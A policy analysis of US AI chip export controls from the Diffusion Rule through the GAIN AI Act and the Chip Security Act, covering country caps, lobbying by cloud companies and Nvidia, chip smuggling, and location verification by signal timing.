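A month before the rule, Sam Winter-Levy described three strategies in *The AI Export Dilemma* (Carnegie Endowment, December 2024), after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts in the United States, the Gulf and India.

A strategy of control would keep the best chips and models inside a small club of allies. Most of its supporters were national security officials and analysts who expected AI to become very powerful soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked in a widely read memo whether America wanted AI infrastructure "controlled by some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". A host government could steal a model or seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Other supporters cared more about safety and feared that developers would have even less time for testing if more countries could build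 frontier models.

A strategy of diffusion is the same as market spread, but the Diffusion Rule, despite its name, was not an example of it. Chipmakers and venture capital firms favoured the strategy, as did analysts who expected slower progress in AI. Meta strongly opposed controls on models. Supporters of diffusion thought customers would find it costly to leave the first supplier to reach them. They also warned that controls could create competitors, as American limits on satellite exports may have done. Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying American chips, had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

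A strategy of leverage would trade access to chips for concessions, country by country, but its supporters wanted different concessions. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted to use chips only to improve AI security and safety. A buyer's government might have to report AI incidents, protect models from theft or make data centres check their customers. Traditional foreign policy officials wanted a wider range of concessions, which could include distancing the country from Huawei, voting a certain way at the United Nations or giving access to military bases.

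The two kinds of leverage can conflict. If the White House offered Saudi Arabia chips in return for recognising Israel, it might accept a poorly guarded data centre to close the deal, which would defeat Heim and O'Keefe's purpose. Winter-Levy thought Trump would probably use chips for such goals, and might not bargain very hard with Gulf rulers he knew well.

Washington had already tried leverage on G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Before Microsoft could ship chip components for their partnership, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. The deal also reportedly included security protocols. But the licences took so long that Microsoft complained repeatedly, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China was citing the delays as evidence that America was an unreliable partner. Negotiating separately with every country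 that wanted chips would have multiplied this problem.

### How the rule worked

The Diffusion Rule offered standard terms instead. Its text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), first required a licence for chip exports to every country, then sorted countries into three groups.

The first group was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany. Companies from these countries could buy chips there without a licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass them on to outsiders. They also could not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The second group was China and other countries under an American arms embargo, where the strict existing rules stayed in place. The third group was all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion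 Export* (2025). It included Poland, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia.

For this middle group, BIS limited total computing power instead of the number of chips, using the same arithmetic score as in its controls on China. An H100 scores about 16,000, so a limit of 26.9 million allows about 1,700 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains most of the limits below.

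| How chips could reach the middle group | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| An approved company from outside the allied group | About 5 billion per company in each country by the end of 2027 | About 320,000 |
| An approved company from the allied group | A quarter of its computing power across all these countries, and less than 7% in any one | Under 70,000 in one country, if it owns a million |

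If the chips were busy 40% of the time, 1,700 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a frontier training run when BIS wrote the rule. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s in one cluster would need about two months. A determined government could therefore train a strong model despite the caps. BIS meant the caps to hold the middle group behind a frontier that it expected to keep advancing.

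BIS's guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists the security conditions that approved companies had to meet, including checks on owners, staff and suppliers, special protection against cyberattacks, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding standard for cloud services that handle American government data. In return, an approved company's chips did not count against the host country's cap. One such company could hold six times as many chips in a country as all ordinary licences allowed there. The White House also offered to double the cap of any government that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with Washington's. The security conditions were the narrow leverage that Heim and O'Keefe wanted, but the clean-energy clause went a little further.

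Finally, the rule controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, and nobody can take it back. If a closed model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, BIS would normally refuse to let companies send its weights outside the allied group. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models weaker than the best public ones. Foreigners could still use American models over the internet.

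BIS designed the rule with several aims. The worldwide licence requirement and the limits on resale served strategic denial, while the exemptions for allies, small orders and approved companies preserved much of the export market. BIS also cited the risk of misuse, including AI helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. It hoped to gain time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the strongest models and largest clusters spread. This last aim concerns safety oversight, but the rule required no safety tests of American developers.

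### Objections from companies and capped countries

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule unrealistic and unenforceable, and said it would shut American companies out of important markets, according to Nury Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. Cloud companies disliked the limits on how much of their computing power they could place abroad. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that countries facing caps on chip imports would turn to China.

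The warning about China was weak at the time. Winter-Levy pointed out that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies and was unlikely to export many. He thought it might compete sooner in data centres that only run models, which can use weaker chips. The cap's small cost to American companies in 2025 could therefore have grown much larger by 2030.

The complaint about enforcement was stronger. In principle, smugglers could have matched a country's three-year allocation in one year by setting up 30 shell companies that each ordered 1,700 chips. Anthropic supported the rule but saw the same weakness, and in April 2025 it asked for tighter regulation, with a lower limit on small orders. Chipmakers agreed about the weakness but wanted less regulation.

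Capped countries objected to their lower rank as well as to the size of their caps. The allied group included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO allies, said that the rule "risks creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". A German company could have bought chips freely for Munich but not for Warsaw. BIS reasonably wanted to limit the allied group to countries with good safeguards against diversion, but it is hard to believe that Estonia posed enough risk to justify the insult. One of Winter-Levy's industry sources had predicted that country caps would become a "trustometer" that showed each government how far Washington trusted it.

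In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz defended the idea of the rule but accepted that some capped countries probably belonged in the top group and that a simpler version might be possible. He thought critics who talked about "broad partner ecosystems" mostly meant the Gulf states and Malaysia, where chips would be most likely to leak to China. If he was right, moving Poland and Portugal into the top group would have answered the diplomatic complaint but not the commercial one.

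### Why the Trump administration dropped it

The Commerce Department justified the rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". David Sacks had argued more broadly that the country whose technology spread fastest would win the AI race, and complained that almost 200 pages of regulation hindered even close partners.

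The administration kept the aim of strategic denial but rejected the idea that denying China required limits on everyone else. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI technology as a package. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists it among three AI orders from that month.

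The department promised a replacement rule, but none came for 18 months.

### What leverage bought in the Gulf

Washington could bargain with the Gulf states without the Diffusion Rule, because exports of advanced chips to them had required licences since the 2023 controls. This is why Microsoft had to wait for its G42 shipments. The end of the rule mattered more for countries such as Poland and India, where chip exports had not required licences before the rule.

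The November 2025 licences for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each covered 35,000 GB300 chips. A GB300 does at least twice as much work as an H100, so each licence was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a whole country over three years. The rule would still have allowed a sale of this size to a buyer with approved status. The new approach differed mainly in how buyers qualified, since the rule published one set of security conditions for everyone, whereas the Gulf states negotiated theirs.

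The security conditions and promised Emirati investment that came out of those negotiations, together with G42's earlier break with Huawei, are decent evidence that countries will make concessions to get chips. But the UAE's exemption from licences in July 2026 shows the risk of using chips as leverage on many issues, because help against Iran, an unrelated dispute, became one reason to relax control over chips.

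### The rules in 2026

For a year and a half the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. Because it had replaced parts of the older rules, exporters were unsure which licence requirements still applied. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country needed a licence wherever it received the chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

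In November 2026 a new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights. Morrison Foerster report that it restored the earlier licence requirements for countries on BIS's lists of security concerns, and added Singapore and four other countries because of the risk of diversion. The new rule also restricted data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that one reason for concern was Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of renting computing power to Chinese companies.

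| Destination | Under the Diffusion Rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No cap for companies from allied countries | No general licence requirement |
| Poland | Capped | No general licence requirement |
| United Arab Emirates | Capped | No licence for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Capped | Licence required |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Capped | Licence required, with an exemption for most American-headquartered users |

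The new rule is mainly meant to deny access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop people from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule sets no allocation that a country can raise by improving its security. A government in the middle group therefore has less to bargain for, although BIS can still attach conditions to individual licences.

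### Why other countries want their own compute

Though BIS never enforced the control on weights, the government still had the legal power to restrict AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards, according to Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser in Lawfare. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

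Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries then lost access without warning. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July foreigners regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

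The June order was in one way much broader than the Diffusion Rule, because the rule would have kept the strongest weights out of most countries but let people there use the models remotely. The rule also published its threshold and named the exempt allies in advance. The order did neither, perhaps because the department was reacting to a sudden discovery. An ally that had disliked its place on the rule's 2025 list was worse off under the order.

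Woodward and Rogoyski compare the likely reaction with Europe's decision to build the Galileo satellite navigation system. The United States had never cut its allies off from GPS, but Europe could afford an alternative and built one. They think most countries can run models on their own soil, especially open-weight ones, and can pool money with their neighbours. Few can train frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for them. Europe has begun to act on similar worries. A 2026 proposal published by the Council of the EU calls the Union's shortage of data centres a "significant threat" to its ability to benefit from AI, partly because companies have to send important work through foreign cloud providers.

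This wish for domestic compute differs from China's policy of self-reliance because most of these countries would fill their data centres with American chips. A French data centre with Nvidia chips protects its users if Washington cuts off access to an American model, but not if Washington stops selling chips. Fear of American controls brings Nvidia customers as long as buyers worry more about losing access to models than to chips. If they worried equally about both, they would have the same reason as Beijing to look for another supplier.

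### What the rule could and could not combine

Some of the rule's aims were compatible. A company that protected its chips from Chinese spies was a safer customer, so BIS could let it buy more. The approved-company route therefore served denial, security and sales together, and Washington could have kept it without the country caps.

The caps were harder to reconcile with the other aims. To limit how many countries could reach the frontier, they had to prevent some sales that companies wanted to make. They also annoyed governments whose cooperation Washington needed, and ranking countries publicly caused annoyance even where the cap was too high to restrict purchases. People's views on whether a small delay justified the lost sales and resentment depended on how soon they expected AI to become dangerous, so no set of caps could have satisfied everyone.

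People worried about AI safety also disagreed about what chip controls should achieve. Mowshowitz argued for keeping the American lead in computing power, although he would rather nobody built superintelligence soon. In a comment on his essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that urging America to win the race was the opposite of promoting international cooperation. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought Western control of chips might make it easier to negotiate a ban with China, but would give up that advantage for a few more years before AI became dangerous.

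When the rule ended, supporters of market spread got what they wanted, and supporters of denial eventually got a narrower replacement. Diplomats could still trade individual licences for favours. Supporters of leverage for AI security lost the most, because the rule had given companies in about 120 countries a continuing reason to meet American security standards. Safety advocates also lost a way to slow the spread of the strongest models. The licensing system would have shown officials where most large clusters outside the allied group were, and that was lost too. A Polish company can now build a cluster of any size at home without American permission or an American security inspection, as long as it limits how much Chinese companies use it.

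## The GAIN AI Act: security arguments and cloud companies' interest in chip supply

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. That September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, responded by proposing the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers first. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. The Senate passed it in October as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy bill, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December.

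### What the bill required

The U.S. Congress's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) is a fuller version, which Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced as a separate bill in November. It required a licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to any company based in China or another embargoed country, or with a parent company there. BIS would have had to refuse the licence unless the seller certified that:

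- it had advertised the chips, given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them, and put serious American buyers ahead of the foreign one (a "right of first refusal");
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause a backlog, or reduce production for Americans, within 12 months;
- it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms.

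The bill covered any data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800 on BIS's measure of processing power, and weaker chips that had enough processing power for their size. These limits alone would not have covered the H20, but the bill also included chips with memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20's is about 4,000. The bill exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it probably would not have covered the RTX PRO 5500 cards that Chinese companies later ordered by the million.

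The November bill also loosened some export controls. An American company that BIS designated as "trusted" could send chips to any country outside the embargoed group without the usual licence, if it kept ownership and control of them. The company would need good physical and digital security and yearly audits or attestations, and could not place most of its computing power abroad. This resembled the Diffusion Rule's route for approved companies, but without the country caps.

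### Two invented orders

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H20s to Alibaba. It posts a public notice and waits three weeks. A start-up in Ohio asks for 2,000 chips and a university asks for 500. Each then has three more weeks to take real steps towards buying them. Only the start-up signs a contract, which leaves 18,000 chips for Alibaba.

The backlog test would be a bigger obstacle, because few American companies would want the H20 when they can buy better chips. Say an American cloud company has ordered 50,000 of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips and will get them four months late. The bill counted a chip as comparable if it used a substantially similar production process or supply. If BIS decided that the Blackwell was comparable to the H20, Nvidia could not certify the sale and Alibaba would not get its chips.

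However, an order counted as backlogged only if it took longer than "commercially standard" delivery times. In late 2024, buyers had to wait about a year for new Blackwell orders. If BIS had accepted a year as standard, Alibaba could have received its chips while American buyers waited. BIS would also have written the detailed guidance, so an administration that wanted to allow sales to China could have made the test very weak.

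Suppose Microsoft had wanted to put 20,000 Blackwells in its own data centre in Saudi Arabia. As a trusted company, it would have needed no licence and would not have had to offer the chips to anyone else, even if the Ohio start-up was waiting for the same model. The exemption would have done nothing for domestic supply, but it would have made it easier for American cloud companies to expand into foreign markets.

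### Who supported the bill and why

Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that the GAIN AI Act was "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). He said chips should not go to China while Americans were waiting for them. Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that small businesses and start-ups should not have to queue behind "China's tech giants". The November bill would have helped them less than she implied, because it barred officials from choosing between American buyers, so Nvidia could still have served Microsoft before a start-up.

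Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote to Senate leaders in September. They argued that chips for China used the same scarce memory and packaging as chips for Americans, and that advanced chips mattered directly to national security.

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had publicly backed the GAIN AI Act and that officials in Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Anthropic was also in favour, while Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Reuters' summary of the report in Business Recorder, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

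| Actor | Stated reason | What it stood to gain or lose (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Americans should come first | A limit on sales to China that an "America First" White House would find awkward to oppose |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Supply for start-ups and universities; national security | No obvious commercial gain |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith wanted easier exports to "trusted" data centres (said in July 2025, before the bill) | Earlier access to chips; fewer licences abroad |
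| Amazon | None in public | The same as Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers chip sales to China dangerous | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | There is no shortage, and the bill would restrict competition worldwide | Sales to China; freedom to choose its customers |
| Google | None | The same as Amazon |
| Meta | None | Earlier access to chips |

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer (*What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*) that AI companies were afraid to speak out because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". If he is right, a company that said nothing about the bill could still have wanted it.

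### Was there a shortage?

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, quoted both statements in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* and called the shortage nonexistent.

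Supporters of the act quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had told investors in August, "Everything's sold out." Nvidia later said he had meant cloud rentals, not chips. The analyst Paul Triolo thought waits of several months might be normal for such complicated products. But Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that since 2022 customers had wanted many more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make, so any sold to China would have left fewer for other buyers.

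Nvidia also said that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other chips. This could be true of H20s it has already made, but it is harder to believe of new ones, because making them takes memory and factory time that Nvidia could use for Blackwells.

Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily fill its American orders and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it little. One can add that if chips were scarce, Nvidia could sell to Americans whatever it did not sell to China. Either way, it would lose little revenue in the short run. Nvidia had more reason to worry about its long-term position in China, because customers who cannot rely on deliveries will start writing their software for Huawei's chips.

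### Paperwork, prices and electricity

The reply also depends on sales being easy to certify. Howell expected the paperwork to delay deliveries to Americans as well as foreigners. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objected that a company could honestly predict no backlog and then face punishment because a supplier had trouble six months later. The senators had tried to address this in November by defining "backlog" and limiting the forecast to what the seller knew, but the term "commercially standard" was still vague.

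Brookings also argued that a right of first refusal lowers prices, since foreign buyers will offer less for chips that an American buyer may take at the last minute, and that competitors could learn from the public notices. The second objection was stronger against the September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which required sellers to publish the price and quantity of each deal. Under the November bill, sellers did not have to reveal prices, customers, contract terms or delivery dates.

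Howell's other main complaint was that the bill was protectionist because it rationed chips too weak to threaten national security. Supporters who wanted Americans served first would have had little objection to that description. Those who wanted to deny China computing power thought the chips did threaten security, since the H20 is good at running trained models.

Finally, Brookings argued that American companies lacked electricity more than chips. It quoted Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of "the space or the power" and not really of processors. Andrew Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also thought power might be the bottleneck, though he expected chips to become one at some point. If they were right, few American companies would have claimed chips meant for China, and the bill would have had little effect. A company might still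 have bought chips just to keep them from a Chinese competitor, and the November bill would have required BIS to write rules for requests made in bad faith.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" describes alliances between moral campaigners and businesses. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers supported them more quietly. But the two groups cared about different things, and the bootleggers would have gone out of business if the Baptists had persuaded everyone to stop drinking.

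Much of this fits the GAIN AI Act. Senator Banks and the advocacy groups argued in public for security and fairness, while Amazon made its case to Senate staff in private. The text also changed in ways that suited cloud companies. The September amendment had no exemption for trusted companies and urged BIS to refuse all exports of the most powerful chips to adversaries. By November the senators had added the exemption, removed the call for refusal, and excused chips that a company makes only for its own use from the certification. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips.

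Hood's and Jassy's remarks suggest that the exemption may have mattered more to their companies than the right to buy first. investingLive (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic favoured the exemption, and Smith had asked for something similar in July. Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025) reports that he wanted the Emirati deal to become a template for American companies to run secure data centres abroad under light controls. None of this shows who asked for the November changes.

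The model fits less well in other ways. Supporters made the commercial argument fairly openly, since Warren and Banks both talked about Americans waiting for chips. The opponents' coalition also combined a commercial interest with a public reason. Nvidia wanted sales, and David Sacks argued that the world should run on American technology. The model therefore describes both sides and does not help to decide which was right.

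What an actor stands to gain from the bill is not necessarily its motive. Google stood to gain about as much as Amazon from the exemption and from the rule on chips for internal use, but it took no position. Brookings, which discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are donors, published an attack on the bill both companies supported. Some people suspect that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google. That may be why Anthropic felt free to support the bill, but it doesn't explain why the company wanted to, and its executives have argued for export controls for years.

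A better test of a company's motive is whether it would still support the bill without the clause that benefits it, but Congress never made Microsoft or Amazon make that choice.

### How the bill failed and what happened to its parts

Sacks was already urging Republican senators to drop the measure in September 2025, as Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) describes. The Senate kept it, in a package of amendments senators considered uncontroversial, but the House's version of the defence bill did not include it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Opponents therefore only had to persuade the negotiators combining the two versions to leave it out, rather than win a vote against it.

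Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December. He called the act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That claim is hard to defend for the November text, which restricted only sales to adversaries and made some other exports easier. It is easier to defend for the September amendment, which required licences for a wider range of countries. Within days the measure was out of the bill. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, attributes this to lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes it as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon as well as for China hawks.

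There is no public sign that the coalition broke up before it lost. But its members valued different clauses, and the government could later adopt one without the others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the domestic-supply clause alone when it made H200 sales to China possible. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that their sales will not delay American orders beyond normal delivery times or divert factory capacity from American customers. Banks later said that this rule contained the core principles of his bill.

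People who had backed the bill to keep chips from China got much less. BIS went on to approve hundreds of thousands of chips for China, despite the certification and a worldwide shortage of the memory those chips use. The January rule is only a partial test of the bill because it left out the public notice and the right of first refusal, but it suggests that putting American customers first is a poor substitute for a ban when the agency in charge wants to approve sales.

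Banks and Warren then wrote a more direct ban. The U.S. Congress's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which they introduced in April with four other senators, would forbid selling adversaries chips more powerful than the H200. It keeps the exemption for trusted American companies and extends it to their subsidiaries. In July the Senate put a version into its next defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and a check on American supply among the key provisions, but does not mention the exemption.

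## The Chip Security Act: tracking chips without a remote off switch

Export controls restrict who may buy advanced American chips, but they do little to show where the chips are after the sale. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make companies check that chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and by 9 December 2026 the final version of the annual defence bill contained language from it. The act attracted so much support partly because it would not require a way to switch off smuggled chips or involve examining what any chip computes.

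### How much smuggling there is

Smugglers usually begin with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, and others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

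*The New York Times* reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s. The *Financial Times* found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. (The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI.) The *Financial Times* figure equals $4 billion a year, so the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, though they cover different periods and smuggling is hard to measure accurately.

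Smuggling is small next to the sales Washington has permitted. BIS approved about 879,000 chips for China, over six times the estimated number smuggled in 2024, although Beijing has kept most of the approved chips out. But smugglers can supply chips that no licence covers. Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still banned in China and far better than anything Chinese companies could make.

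Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went to DeepSeek. A US federal indictment alleges that a Chinese chief executive worked with Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, to divert Nvidia technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a problem. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself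 had followed the rules. Few people now doubt that smuggling happens, but there is still disagreement about its scale and how much of it Nvidia could have prevented.

### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Satellite navigation does not work well for this purpose. GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can easily fake them. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message over the internet:

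1. A trusted "landmark" server, at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

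The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

Suppose a company has promised to keep a chip in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets the signed reply within 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so in that time a signal can reach a chip at most 600 kilometres away and return. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away, and light would need more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip cannot be there.

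The real margin is wider than this because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A 4-millisecond reply therefore puts the chip within about 400 kilometres, and the time the chip spends signing reduces that distance further.

Nearly all of this method's errors make a chip look farther away than it is. A congested network can delay a reply, so a slow reply is a reason to test again, not proof of a crime. To make a distant chip look close, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put it in another device near Singapore. The method is also too coarse to detect a chip that went from Malaysia to Indonesia, because a 600-kilometre circle around Singapore includes a good part of Sumatra. The CAIS Action Fund says timing can place a chip to within about 50 miles. That requires a reply in roughly half a millisecond, which is possible only if a server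 is close to the data centre.

IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is the price of a few hundred H200s at most. IAPS researchers think the update to Nvidia's firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, might cost less than $1 million. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund notes that Nvidia has said location software is "technically feasible to develop".

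A bigger weakness is that tracking works only if the chip responds. A smuggler can unplug a chip, take it to Shenzhen and never let it contact a landmark server again, and it will do AI calculations as well as before. The exporter learns only that the chip has stopped responding, and has to find out whether someone stole it, broke it or disconnected it.

Knowing that chips are missing is still useful when the buyer wants to buy more. If 3,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips stop reporting, Nvidia can refuse the next order and BIS can send an inspector. This works less well against the shell companies that Grunewald describes, which buy once and disappear. Even then, the seller would learn of the problem within days and could check the next new customer with the same address or freight company more carefully.

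### How the bill changed between 2025 and 2026

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the act in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, led the Senate version. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, was short and fairly strict. It required location verification on every exported AI chip within 180 days, and it required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

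Huizenga and his allies then loosened it. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives added on-site audits as an alternative. A year later, Huizenga offered a much longer version for the House's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which gives companies and the Commerce Department many more choices.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
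| What companies must use | Location verification | Audits, written attestations, timing checks or another method Commerce accepts |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year, after a study and public consultation |
| Stronger methods later | Commerce must require any that it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Methods Commerce must study | Protection against tampering, checks on what chips compute, ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips | Protection against tampering |
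| Kill switches and geofences | No mention | Nothing in the act directs Commerce to require them |
| Changes to hardware | No mention | Nothing in the act directs Commerce to require them for location checks |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rules would unduly burden American competitiveness, among other conditions |

A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, and a geofence stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The CAIS Action Fund overstates the text when it says that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The June version only bars interpreting the act as directing Commerce to require them. Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and another clause preserves Commerce's powers under other export laws. The act would not stop a future administration from requiring kill switches, but the administration would need authority from another law.

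The choice of method matters more in practice. Written attestations are open mainly to American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips, so Microsoft could account for its chips in Saudi Arabia by signing a statement. The GAIN AI Act would have excused the same kind of company from licences. This concession is sensible because chips are rarely stolen from these companies' own buildings. A distributor in Malaysia would probably face audits or timing checks, and audits are the weaker check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can borrow chips for the day, the kind of problem that nuclear inspectors address by arriving unannounced.

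Rehman, who admits having no legal training, also complains that some deadlines are longer than the time left before AI becomes very powerful. The June text supports this, since its slowest part gives Commerce two years to assess stronger methods and then up to two more to require them. A chip might therefore not need better protection against tampering until the end of 2030.

Commerce also gained discretion over verification. The committee's March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. Weak methods will therefore satisfy the law if officials recommend them. Given how BIS applied the domestic-supply condition on H200 sales, this is a serious risk for anyone who wants strict controls.

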